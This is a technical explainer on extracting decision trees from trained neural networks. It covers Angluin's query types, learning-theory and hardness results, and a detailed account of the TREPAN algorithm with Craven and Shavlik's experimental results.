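Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, classified the questions a learner can ask an oracle, meaning whatever answers them. In rule extraction, the oracle is the trained network. The five-input unit from the first section, which is active when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0, is enough to illustrate these questions.

In a membership query, the learner gives the oracle one complete input and asks for its class. For example, if x1 and x2 are true and the other three inputs are false, the sum is 1, so the answer is "active".

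In a subset query, the learner gives the oracle a region of inputs and asks whether every input in it has a given class. Suppose the region is all inputs with x1 and x2 true, and the class is "active". The answer is no, because the unit is inactive when x3 is also false and x5 is true. In Angluin's full version, the oracle gives a counterexample like this one with each "no". In a restricted version, it answers only yes or no.

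In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description and asks whether it agrees with the target on every input. The description "active exactly when x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false" fails because it leaves out other active inputs, such as the one where only x1 and x3 are true. A subset query about the same region would succeed.

Which queries are practical depends on the oracle. Angluin remarks that if the oracle is a human expert classifying X-rays of possible tumours, it may be hard for a program to generate a complete artificial X-ray, and questions about general descriptions may work better. With a neural network, membership queries are easier than subset queries, because a membership query takes only one run of the network, while a subset query needs a proof about every input in the region.

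An equivalence query covers all possible inputs, but random sampling can replace it. The learner draws inputs from some distribution and compares its description with the target on each of them. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the description. To keep the chance of ever accepting a description that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs below δ, the learner can test its i-th description on

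(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2) / ε

inputs, rounded up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that means 74 inputs for the first description and 199 for the tenth. Because the target is the network, a description that is wrong on a share ε of inputs has a fidelity of 1 − ε on that distribution.

Accepting approximate agreement can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a network with twenty true-or-false inputs is active on just one combination of them. A learner limited to membership queries may need 1,048,575 of them to find that combination. But if all combinations are equally likely, the description "never active" is wrong on fewer than one input in a million. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much the one exception matters.

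### Growing a rule from one example

Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method learns from training examples and queries, which Craven's thesis specifies were subset queries. Valiant's 1984 learner also used both. As Angluin describes it, this learner takes an example of the class that none of its rules covers yet and turns it into a rule with one condition for each feature. It then tries dropping the conditions one at a time, making a subset query about each shorter rule and leaving the condition out if the answer is yes.

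Suppose the example for the five-input unit has x1, x2 and x3 true and x4 and x5 false.

| Condition to drop | Conditions left | Lowest sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, not x4, not x5 | −1 | keep x1 |
| x2 | x1, x3, not x4, not x5 | 1 | drop x2 |
| x3 | x1, not x4, not x5 | −3 | keep x3 |
| not x4 | x1, x3, not x5 | 1 | drop "not x4" |
| not x5 | x1, x3 | −3 | keep "not x5" |

Five queries produce a maximally general rule, "if x1 and x3 and not x5, then the unit is active". One pass is enough because a condition the learner needed for a small region is still needed when the region grows. Two more uncovered examples lead to the unit's other two rules, so the complete description takes 15 subset queries, compared with 243 possible conjunctions.

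Craven and Shavlik report experiments in which their method was more efficient than conventional search-based ones. This is plausible because, with twenty features, each rule takes twenty subset queries regardless of its length, while even a search limited to three literals has up to 9,921 candidates. But the learner's running time also depends on the number of maximally general rules, and Angluin points out that there can be exponentially more of these than the shortest description needs. The query count also leaves out the computation needed to answer each query.

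The 1994 paper also gives an algorithm for M-of-N rules, which suit subset queries too. A learner that has found "x1 and x3 and not x5" could then query x1 AND 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, which combines that conjunction with "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and x2 and not x5".

A membership query can replace a subset query if turning a feature on never takes an example out of the class. The worst case for a rule is then the example in which the features it requires are true and all the others are false, so if the network assigns that example to the class, the rule always holds. Angluin uses this to learn a target of m such rules over n features with at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m·n membership queries. Saito and Nakano's first sample run was the same test, but they applied it to networks that need not meet the condition.

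### Why TREPAN uses membership queries

Answering a subset query about a network, such as "Is every input in this region in class C?", is the same as testing the rule "if the input is in this region, the class is C". Craven's thesis states that validity interval analysis could serve as the oracle for a learner that makes subset queries. The learner would propose rules, and Thrun's linear programs would check them.

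*Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning* (1994) proves that a randomised learner with subset and superset queries can exactly identify any Boolean circuit in expected polynomial time. A superset query tests whether a region contains every member of the class. The proof doesn't help much with extraction, because the learner's output is another circuit, which may be no easier to read than the network, and because the theorem assumes an oracle that answers correctly.

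Validity interval analysis falls slightly short of such an oracle, because a failed proof does not determine the answer or provide a counterexample. A learner that drops conditions one by one would have to treat every failed proof as a "no", so it would keep some conditions that it could safely have dropped.

The risk of such overly specific rules is one of Craven's three reasons for using membership queries in TREPAN. Membership queries are also simpler and take less computation to answer, and they work with almost any learned model, even one with no weights to analyse.

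Learning from queries gives up the proof that interval analysis can provide. With twenty true-or-false features, a rule with three conditions covers 131,072 inputs. A successful interval test proves that the rule matches the network on all of them, while a membership query checks only one. One can therefore measure how often a TREPAN tree agrees with the network, but nothing in the procedure proves that any path through the tree agrees with the network on every input that follows it.

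Craven also changed the output from the separate rules of the 1994 algorithm to a decision tree. As separate rules accumulate, it gets harder to find inputs that none of them covers, a problem he also sees in Thrun's method. A decision tree assigns a class to every input from the start, so the learner only has to find the parts of the tree that match the network poorly, which Craven considers much simpler.

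### What learning theory guarantees

If extraction is learning, we should be able to use theorems about learning to estimate how much work it takes to reach a given fidelity. Craven looks for such theorems in Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees examples drawn from a distribution D and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a description that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in the number of features n, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. Most of the theorems below assume that some tree of size s matches the target exactly.

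Craven's thesis covers the results known by 1996, and *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) summarises later ones. In the table, "uniform" means all combinations of feature values are equally likely.

| Result | Learner uses | Main assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989) | random examples | true-or-false features | a tree, possibly far larger than s |
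| Kushilevitz and Mansour (1991) | membership queries | true-or-false features, uniform | a polynomial |
| Bshouty (1993) | membership and equivalence queries | true-or-false features | an AND/OR formula three layers deep |
| Auer and colleagues (1995) | random examples | none about the target | the best tree with two levels of tests |
| Blanc and colleagues (2022) | membership queries | true-or-false features, uniform | a small tree |

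Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes time n^O(log s) and can produce a tree about that large. The running time is exponential in the target tree's rank, which measures how bushy the tree is. A balanced tree with 32 leaves has rank 5, while a chain of tests with a leaf at every step has rank 1, however long it is. Nobody knows in advance what rank a tree needs to describe a particular network.

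Membership queries make the problem much easier if the output doesn't have to be a tree. Kushilevitz and Mansour's polynomial is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd number of certain features are true, and few doctors would accept that as an explanation. Craven thinks Bshouty's formulas may be reasonably comprehensible, but the algorithm's running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the target *exactly*. A network might agree with a five-node tree on 99% of inputs, yet matching it on every input might take an enormous tree.

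(Craven says that Bshouty's result makes trees PAC learnable from membership queries alone. That is slightly too strong. Angluin's conversion replaces each equivalence query with random examples, so the learner also needs inputs drawn from D. The network can label them, but they have to come from somewhere.)

TREPAN generates inputs from its own estimate of the distribution. Craven calls this a reasonable heuristic but concedes that the PAC guarantees hold only for samples from the true distribution, which is a practical problem. A large collection of unlabelled cases would provide such samples.

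Craven thinks a variant called agnostic PAC learning is closer to what rule extraction needs. It doesn't assume that the target is a tree, and requires only that the learner come within ε of the best description in a chosen class, such as trees with at most five nodes. Auer and colleagues' algorithm, T2, does this for trees with two levels of tests. Its extension to d levels takes on the order of n^d · m^(d−1) · log m steps for n features and m examples, so each extra level multiplies the number of steps by about n·m, or 20,000 for 20 features and 1,000 examples. Two levels are often too few, and T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of fifteen problems.

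### Finding the smallest tree

None of the table's algorithms for true-or-false features efficiently finds a small tree for every distribution. Koch and colleagues proved that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist, even with membership queries. They mention converting an accurate but inscrutable model into a readable one as a use for learning with queries. Researchers had studied the complexity of extraction since at least Golea's 1996 paper, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*.

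Their theorem concerns a target that some tree of size s computes exactly, with s proportional to n. The learner may make membership queries and draw random examples from D, and must output a tree of size s that is wrong on at most a small constant share of D. If it could always do this in polynomial time, a randomised algorithm could also decide in polynomial time whether a logical formula can be true (the SAT problem), which hardly anyone expects to be possible.

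The proof encodes a graph as a function with one true-or-false input per vertex. The function is true when exactly two inputs are true and an edge joins their vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. In a star-shaped graph, the hub alone is a cover, so a tree can test the hub's input first and answer "false" if that input is false. If a graph needs a larger cover, the tree must make more tests before it can do this. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, a cover of k vertices gives a tree of size at most k + m + m·n. If the smallest cover has k′ vertices, the tree must have size at least k′ + m.

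The term m·n is so large that it hides the difference between k and k′. Koch and colleagues therefore build a larger function in which everything except that term grows by a factor of ℓ + 1. Once ℓ is large enough, one can tell from the size of the smallest tree whether the graph has a small cover, which is NP-hard to determine even approximately. To extend the result to trees that only approximate the function, they identify a small set of inputs such that any tree matching the function on those inputs must be large. The function's definition uses only the graph's edges, so membership queries are easy to answer. Earlier proofs, which covered only learning from random examples, built the hard problem's solution into the target function, so a learner could recover it with queries.

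The theorem still holds if the learner receives the target and the distribution explicitly, even if the target is itself a decision tree. Any decision tree over true-or-false features converts directly into a network with one hidden unit for each path that ends in "true", so some networks are among the hard cases. Access to their weights would not make a smallest tree easy to find, so the difficulty does not come from treating the network as a black box.

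*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree can be larger than the smallest one by any fixed factor, such as ten.

The problem is much easier under the uniform distribution, where Blanc and colleagues' algorithm takes poly(n)·s^O(log log s) steps, which is almost polynomial. Real data are rarely uniform, though. In medical records, for example, symptoms tend to occur together. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) partly addresses this with a learner that also tests the distribution and may reject it instead of returning a tree without a guarantee. Its running time is higher, at (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), apart from a factor for the confidence level. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) also has a bound quasi-polynomial in s, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the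 tree's size.

Numerical features have received less attention. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) uses a learner that identifies a single threshold test on n points in d dimensions with O(d + log n) queries. But the paper's larger trees have a different label at every leaf, so a tree for a two-class network could contain only one test.

### What this means for a greedy method

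TREPAN chooses one test at a time and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest tree, so it can run quickly without contradicting the hardness theorems. The theorems rule out a fast version that always finds a tree close to the smallest. They don't show that networks trained on real data are hard cases, since the proof uses functions built from graphs. They also don't directly cover trees with M-of-N tests, because they are about trees that test one feature at each node.

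The result closest to TREPAN's procedure is by Kearns and Mansour (1996), who analysed slightly modified versions of C4.5 and CART. They assumed that for every distribution over the inputs, some available test predicts the class at least slightly better than guessing. Under this assumption, greedy tree growing can reach any desired accuracy, with either numerical or true-or-false features. Craven notes that the analysis extends to TREPAN but doesn't show that TREPAN learns efficiently.

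The assumption can fail for very simple networks. Suppose a network assigns an input to the class when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and all inputs are equally likely. Testing x1, x2 or any irrelevant feature alone leaves the chance that an input is in the class at one half on both branches. The M-of-N test 1-of-{x1, x2} is wrong on only a quarter of the inputs. But TREPAN builds its M-of-N tests by starting from the best single-feature test, and here x1 and x2 look no better than the irrelevant features.

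## 1995 to 1996: how TREPAN grows a tree from the network's answers

TREPAN starts with a tree that consists of a single leaf and keeps replacing leaves with tests, much as C4.5 does, except that it can query the network about new inputs at any point. Craven and Shavlik presented a first version in their 1995 conference paper. For his 1996 thesis, Craven changed how the algorithm searches for tests and how it makes up inputs. (The name stands for "trees parroting networks", but a footnote in the thesis admits that the metaphor came first. To trepan a skull is to drill a hole in it.)

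### A queue of leaves

TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's answers. The first leaf predicts the class that the network most often assigns to these examples and some made-up inputs. TREPAN puts the leaf in a queue, together with the training examples and made-up inputs that reach it and a list of constraints that an input must satisfy to reach it. This list is empty for the first leaf.

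In each round, TREPAN takes the leaf at the head of the queue, chooses a test for it, and adds a child for each outcome. Each child has its parent's constraints plus the new outcome, its own examples, and a class. It joins the queue unless a stopping rule makes it a permanent leaf.

The made-up inputs compensate for the shortage of training examples deep in an ordinary decision tree. With 300 training examples, a balanced tree has only about 19 per node four levels down, too few to choose a test or class reliably. TREPAN adds made-up inputs to bring each node up to a minimum sample, which was 1,000 inputs in the conference paper's experiments and 10,000 in the thesis. At the higher setting, a node with 19 training examples receives 9,981 made-up inputs, and the network classifies them all. Nearly all the evidence at such a node is artificial, so the choice of test or class depends heavily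 on how realistic the made-up inputs are.

### Which leaf comes first

C4.5 can expand its leaves in any order without affecting the final tree, because it decides whether to stop at a leaf by looking only at that leaf. TREPAN also has a limit on the size of the whole tree, so the order matters. It ranks each leaf N by

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the share of those for which the leaf's class matches the network's. TREPAN calculates reach by multiplying the shares of inputs that follow each branch on the path to the leaf, so a leaf below branches that take 50% and then 80% of the inputs has a reach of 0.4. If its fidelity is 0.9, its score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. A leaf with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first, even though fewer inputs reach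 it.

The score is the estimated share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get a different answer there than the network gives. The leaves' scores add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network, so a leaf's score is the most that expanding it could add to the tree's fidelity. The actual gain may be much smaller.

The five-input unit from the first section, with its rule x1 AND 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, shows that a split can leave the tree's disagreement with the network unchanged. If each feature is true half the time, independently of the others, the unit is active on a quarter of the inputs. The first leaf therefore predicts "inactive" and scores 0.25. TREPAN splits it on x1, for reasons explained below. The unit is never active when x1 is false, so that leaf is always right. The other leaf receives half the inputs and is wrong on half of those, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.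 The total disagreement is the same as before, though it is now all in one leaf, and only the next split removes it.

In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik say they chose this best-first order to give the user control over the tree's size, since the user can stop the expansion at any point. A tree grown depth-first, one branch at a time, would be lopsided if the user stopped it early.

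### Making up inputs

Craven assumes that no short tree can match most networks equally well everywhere, so he wants the tree to be most faithful where real cases are common. The simplest way to make up inputs, giving every possible combination of values the same chance, would instead suit a user who wanted the tree to match the network equally well everywhere.

Real cases without known classes would be ideal for this purpose, and TREPAN could use them directly. Molecular biologists, for example, have plenty of DNA sequences that nobody has characterised, and a robot can record its sensor readings all day. By default, however, TREPAN uses an instance model, which estimates how input values are distributed. It builds this model from the training data one feature at a time.

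For a discrete feature, the model is a frequency count. If 30% of the training patients smoke, a made-up patient smokes with probability 0.3. For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve over each training value and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ(j))² / (2σ²))

The sum runs over the m training examples, μ(j) is the feature's value in example j, and the width σ is 1/√m. In effect, TREPAN picks a training value at random and adds a little noise. With 100 examples σ is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01, whatever the feature's units. A width of 0.1 noticeably smooths the data for a feature that runs from 0 to 1, but for age in years it is only about five weeks, so the model does little more than repeat the ages of the training patients.

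A more serious problem is that the model treats the features as independent. If half of 300 training patients are men and 15 of the women are pregnant, a made-up patient is pregnant with probability 0.05 regardless of sex, so about one made-up man in twenty is pregnant. The network classifies these men like any other input, and TREPAN may add tests to the tree just to describe those answers.

The conference version uses one such model for the whole tree. The thesis version can also build local models from just the training examples that reach a particular node. After a split on sex, for instance, a local model for the men would contain no pregnancies. Local models rest on less data, so TREPAN adopts one only if the node's examples differ significantly from those behind the model it would otherwise inherit. It tests each feature that the path has not already constrained, using a chi-squared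 test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the two samples in the share of examples below any given value. If any one feature differs significantly, TREPAN replaces the whole model.

Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so TREPAN divides the significance level, 0.10 in the thesis's experiments, by the number of features tested. In the example, none of the 150 men is pregnant, compared with 5% of all 300 patients. The thesis's formula gives a chi-squared value of 7.8, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.1% of the time. TREPAN therefore adopts the local model if it tests four features, which sets the limit at 2.5%. If it tests five, the limit is 2%, and TREPAN keeps generating pregnant men unless another feature differs more clearly. The test is also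 stricter than its stated level suggests, because it treats the two samples as separate although the 150 men are among the 300 patients. This may partly explain why local models made almost no difference to fidelity in Craven's experiments.

### Getting an input to the right node

Every made-up input also has to reach the node it is meant for. This is easy to ensure if each test on the path concerns a single feature. If the path requires x1 > 0.4, TREPAN draws x1 from the part of its distribution above 0.4. An M-of-N test is harder to handle because an input can satisfy it in several ways.

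Craven works through an example with two features. The first, x1, is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 is true half the time. An input reaches the node if x1 > 0.4 and it also satisfies 1-of-{x1 < 0.6, x2}. The first constraint leaves x1 uniform between 0.4 and 1, so the condition x1 < 0.6 now has probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The condition x2 has probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one of the two conditions to enforce, with chances proportional to these probabilities:

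(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 for x1 < 0.6
(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 3/5 for x2

If TREPAN picks x2, it sets x2 to true and draws x1 from anywhere between 0.4 and 1, for example 0.65. For a larger M, it keeps picking conditions until at least M of them hold. To send an input down the other branch, it has to make N − M + 1 of the conditions false, which is two for a 2-of-3 test.

In Craven's own example, this procedure does not quite draw from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although he writes that it does. The table compares the proportions of inputs the procedure produces with the correct proportions, which one could get by drawing x1 and x2 freely and discarding every input that fails the M-of-N test.

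| Conditions that hold | Correct share | Share TREPAN draws |
|---|---|---|
| both | 25% | 40% |
| only x1 < 0.6 | 25% | 20% |
| only x2 | 50% | 40% |

Inputs that satisfy both conditions come up too often because TREPAN can generate them by enforcing either one. Discarding half of them would restore the correct proportions. Without this correction, nodes on the "true" side of an M-of-N test receive too many inputs that satisfy more than M of its conditions. The error affects the choice of tests further down the tree and the fidelity estimates that determine which leaf TREPAN expands next.

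The need to generate inputs also explains why no feature may appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path. Without this rule, conditions chosen to satisfy one test could make another impossible to satisfy. In the worst case, finding even one input that reaches the node would be as hard as the SAT problem from the previous section, because a path of 1-of-3 tests such as 1-of-{a, not b, c} is a formula of the kind that makes SAT hard. If the tests share no features, TREPAN can satisfy them one at a time. Craven adds that the restriction makes the trees easier to read, since readers don't have to work out how two such tests interact. A feature in an M-of-N test may still appear in single-feature tests on the same path, as x1 does in the example.

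TREPAN can also describe a network's behavior on a subset of inputs. Craven suggests fixing some features, such as the patient's sex, and varying the others. The resulting tree covers only that group of patients and may be much shorter than a tree for all patients.

### Building an M-of-N test

To choose a test for a node, TREPAN first finds the best test of a single feature. The candidates are each true-or-false feature, each value of a discrete feature ("colour = red"), and thresholds on continuous features. Each threshold must lie midway between two neighbouring values in the node's training examples, with examples of different classes on either side. TREPAN can safely ignore the other midpoints because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the best threshold always separates examples of different classes.

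The thesis version ranks the candidate tests by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty that C4.5 uses in its simplest version. The conference version uses C4.5's gain ratio, which corrects information gain's bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven dropped the correction in the thesis because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes.

TREPAN starts with the best single-feature test and expands it into an M-of-N test. It uses two operators from ID2-of-3, a program by Murphy and Pazzani (1991) that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from data. One operator adds a condition and keeps M the same, which turns 2-of-{x1, x2} into 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} and makes the test easier to pass. The other adds a condition and raises M by one, which turns the same test into 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} and makes it harder to pass. TREPAN tries both operators with every candidate condition and repeats this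 as long as the results improve.

For the five-input unit, the gains with exact proportions are as follows.

| Node | Test | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First node | x1 | 0.31 |
| First node | 2-of-{x1, x2} | 0.30 |
| First node | 1-of-{x1, x2} | 0.12 |
| Branch where x1 is true | x2 | 0.19 |
| Branch where x1 is true | 2-of-{x2, x3} | 0.31 |
| Branch where x1 is true | 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} | 1.00 |

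At the first node, x1 is the best single feature, and adding any one condition to it lowers the gain, so the test remains x1. On the branch where x1 is true, "x2", "x3" and "not x5" are equally good. Starting from x2, the search reaches 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} in two steps, and this test separates the classes perfectly. The finished tree has two tests, which are together equivalent to the unit's rule.

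The search missed an even better test for the first node, 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5}, which has a gain of 0.59 and agrees with the unit on 30 of the 32 possible inputs. Every route to this test from x1 begins with a step that lowers the gain, and the search takes only steps that raise it. Missing it does no harm if the tree may have a second test, but if the user had allowed only one, TREPAN would have returned a tree with 75% fidelity instead of 94%.

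#### Hill climbing and beam search

The conference version searches by hill climbing, which keeps only the best test found so far. The thesis version uses a beam search that keeps the best two. Craven justifies the change with the example target 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3}. He argues that x1 and "not x1" are equally good seeds, and that hill climbing would miss the target if it started from x1.

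This example does not support the change. Starting from x1, hill climbing can build 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, which is false exactly when at least two of the features are false. That test divides the inputs the same way as the target, with the outcomes swapped. Every M-of-N test has such a mirror image, because it fails exactly when at least N − M + 1 of the opposite conditions hold. The choice between x1 and "not x1" therefore makes no difference, and a second place in the beam can help only if it holds a test that divides the inputs differently from the first.

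#### Keeping the tests short

With so many candidate conditions, some will raise the gain slightly by chance. The thesis version therefore accepts an enlarged test only if it divides the node's inputs significantly differently from the previous test, according to a chi-squared test at the 0.05 level. Larger samples make TREPAN's choices more reliable, but they also let more small refinements pass the chi-squared test. If that test compares the shares of inputs on each branch, a change from 50% to 52% is far from significant with 1,000 inputs but clearly significant with 10,000.

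After the search, TREPAN tries to remove each condition in the order it added them, first keeping M unchanged and then lowering M by one. It accepts a removal that does not reduce the gain. The conference paper mentions neither this step nor the chi-squared check.

TREPAN can also undo an earlier choice during the search by adding its opposite. Exactly one of "x3" and "not x3" is always true, so TREPAN rewrites 2-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x3} as the equivalent test 1-of-{x1, x2}. A test can include two conditions on the same continuous feature if neither implies the other. For example, 3-of-{x1, x4 > 0.5, x4 ≤ 0.9} requires x1 to be true and x4 to be above 0.5 and at most 0.9.

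### When a leaf is pure enough

TREPAN stops expanding a leaf when it is confident that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. Let p be the true share of the most common class. The rule requires every input seen so far to belong to that class, and enough of them to make it unlikely that p is below 1 − ε. A standard confidence interval for a proportion gives the number. If all n inputs agree, its lower end simplifies to

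n / (n + z²),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, the chance of error that the user accepts. Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for n gives

n = z²(1 − ε) / ε.

The conference paper sets both ε and the error probability to 0.05, so z is 1.645 and the rule requires 52 agreeing inputs. The thesis uses an error probability of 0.01, which makes z 2.326, and the same ε would require 103 inputs. If the leaf has too few inputs, TREPAN generates more until it has enough. If even one input disagrees, TREPAN stops and puts the leaf in the queue.

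The formula is an approximation. If exactly 95% of the inputs at a leaf belonged to one class, 52 random inputs would all belong to it 6.9% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%. An exact calculation requires 59 inputs at the 0.05 level. At the 0.01 level it requires only 90, so the formula overestimates the number needed there.

In the thesis version, the formula seldom matters because each node already has 10,000 inputs before TREPAN applies the rule, which is enough for any ε above about 0.0005. In effect, TREPAN stops at a node if the network gives all 10,000 inputs the same class. A leaf with one input in a different class stays in the queue, but its score is so low that TREPAN will probably never expand it.

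The confidence level applies to inputs from the instance model, which can differ a good deal from real ones. Suppose two symptoms each affect 10% of the patients at a leaf and always occur together, and the network disagrees with the leaf's class exactly when both are present. A model that treats the symptoms as independent gives both to only 1% of its made-up patients. There is then a 59% chance that the network will agree with the leaf's class on all 52 patients in a sample, in which case TREPAN will conclude that at least 95% of inputs belong to that class. This is correct for the model's patients, for whom the figure is 99%, but the figure for real patients is only 90%. A larger sample from the same model would probably expose the disagreement, but TREPAN would still underestimate its frequency by a factor of ten when ranking the leaf. Training examples that reach the leaf can also expose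 the disagreement, if there are enough of them.

### How large a tree to return

The user sets the maximum number of tests in the tree. This limit was 15 in the conference paper's experiments and 31 in most of the thesis experiments. A complete binary tree with four levels of tests has 15 tests, and one with five levels has 31. TREPAN stops when the tree reaches the limit or the queue is empty.

In the thesis version, each expansion adds one test, so a run produces a sequence of trees, each an extension of the one before. TREPAN can measure every tree's fidelity on a validation set, data it did not use to grow the trees, and return the best, which may not be the last. In the classification experiments, Craven set aside 10% of the training data for this. With a training set of 270 patients, the validation set would have 27, and a single patient would change the measured fidelity by 3.7 percentage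 points, so the choice between trees of similar quality is partly luck. Real cases without known classes could easily enlarge the validation set, because measuring fidelity requires only the network's answers.

C4.5 and CART instead grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back. The usual argument for this is that a split may achieve nothing by itself but make a useful one possible, which an algorithm that stopped at the first split would never find. Craven replies that the user's limit already rules out large trees, and that he did not see the problem in practice, perhaps because an M-of-N test can often do the work of several single-feature tests. The five-input unit is a small example of the problem, since its first split leaves fidelity at 75% and its second raises it to 100%. TREPAN reaches the second split because it keeps growing the tree to the limit even when fidelity doesn't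 rise, then uses the validation set to pick the best tree.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes TREPAC, an algorithm that grows a tree from a queue, as TREPAN does, but uses PAC bounds to set the amount of data and the number of tests. It can also stop when the error on its training set falls below a chosen level.

Before returning the tree, TREPAN replaces any subtree whose leaves all predict the same class with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions. Such subtrees arise because a split can have positive information gain even when both branches predict the same class. For example, a node where 75% of inputs are active might split into branches where 90% and 60% are active, and both would still predict "active".

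### What it costs to expand a node

Craven shows that expanding one node takes at most on the order of m²n³v² steps. Here m is the number of inputs at the node, n is the number of features, and v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature can take (or 2 if all the features are continuous). Most of the time goes into the search for an M-of-N test, and the bound is the product of three factors:

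- There can be up to about nv rounds, because each round adds a condition and a test can contain about nv of them.
- A round considers up to about mn changes, since each of the n features can have about m thresholds.
- Evaluating one change takes about mnv steps, because TREPAN has to check up to nv conditions on each of m inputs.

In the worst case, doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the time by eight, and doubling the sample multiplies it by four. But real searches usually end after a few conditions, and the thresholds come only from training examples, not from all 10,000 inputs. If every feature is true-or-false, there are no thresholds to try, and the same reasoning gives a bound that grows only in proportion to m.

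Generating the inputs for a node at depth d takes on the order of d·m²nv + d·m·n²v² steps, fewer than the search takes as long as the tree's depth doesn't exceed the number of features. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests, generating the inputs takes the most steps, and the bound falls to d·m²n.

The size of the network does not appear in any of these formulas, because Craven counts one run of the network as a single step. A larger network makes each query slower but doesn't require more queries. Validity interval analysis, by contrast, must solve linear programs for every unit in the network. However, the bound for TREPAN covers only a single node of the tree, and the number of nodes needed for a given fidelity depends on the function the network computes.

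The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2000) later offered the source code for download, in Unix and Windows versions, with an example data set.

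## 1995 to 1997: what TREPAN's experiments found

In their 1995 conference paper, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. In the first, the task is to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. The second contains the records of 303 patients, some of whom have heart disease. The other two come from molecular biology. One task is to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene, and the other is to recognise stretches that code for proteins. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test, and each tree could have at most 15 tests.

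To measure fidelity, they held back a tenth of each data set (a quarter for protein coding), trained a network on the rest, extracted a tree from it, and compared the two on the held-back examples. They repeated this until every example had been held back once. Average fidelity was 95.9% for voting, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein coding and 85.7% for promoters. On every task the extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned directly from the data. TREPAN's improvement over those two programs was statistically significant on every task except promoters.

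On promoters, the trees predicted the true class more often (87.6%) than the network's class (85.7%). They were three points less accurate than the networks (90.6%) but classified about one example in seven differently. With two classes, either the tree or the network is right whenever they disagree, so the trees must have been right in about two fifths of the disagreements.

### Six classification tasks

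For his thesis, Craven repeated these tasks with 10,000 inputs per node and up to 31 tests per tree, and added two more. In the NETtalk task, the classifier receives seven letters of English text and predicts the stress on the middle one. In the telephone task, it diagnoses faults in local telephone lines. Here TREPAN described ensembles of twenty networks that combined their predictions. The ensembles averaged more than 10,000 weights and biases each.

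Craven compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3. ID2-of-3+ builds M-of-N tests much as TREPAN does, but it learns from the true classes of the training examples and uses no network. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
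| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| NETtalk | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

(The summary of the same chapter gives 97.7% as the fidelity for voting.)

The networks were significantly more accurate than C4.5 on all six tasks, and than ID2-of-3+ on all but voting. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both programs on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults, and more accurate than C4.5 on NETtalk. Its leads on promoters and voting could be due to chance. TREPAN's trees were significantly less accurate than the networks on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance levels suggest, because Craven's t-test treats the rounds of testing as independent.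 With ten rounds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples.

On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributes this largely to the limit on tree size. ID2-of-3+ used 137 tests on average, compared with 26 for TREPAN. TREPAN's fidelity on this task rose steadily as its trees grew.

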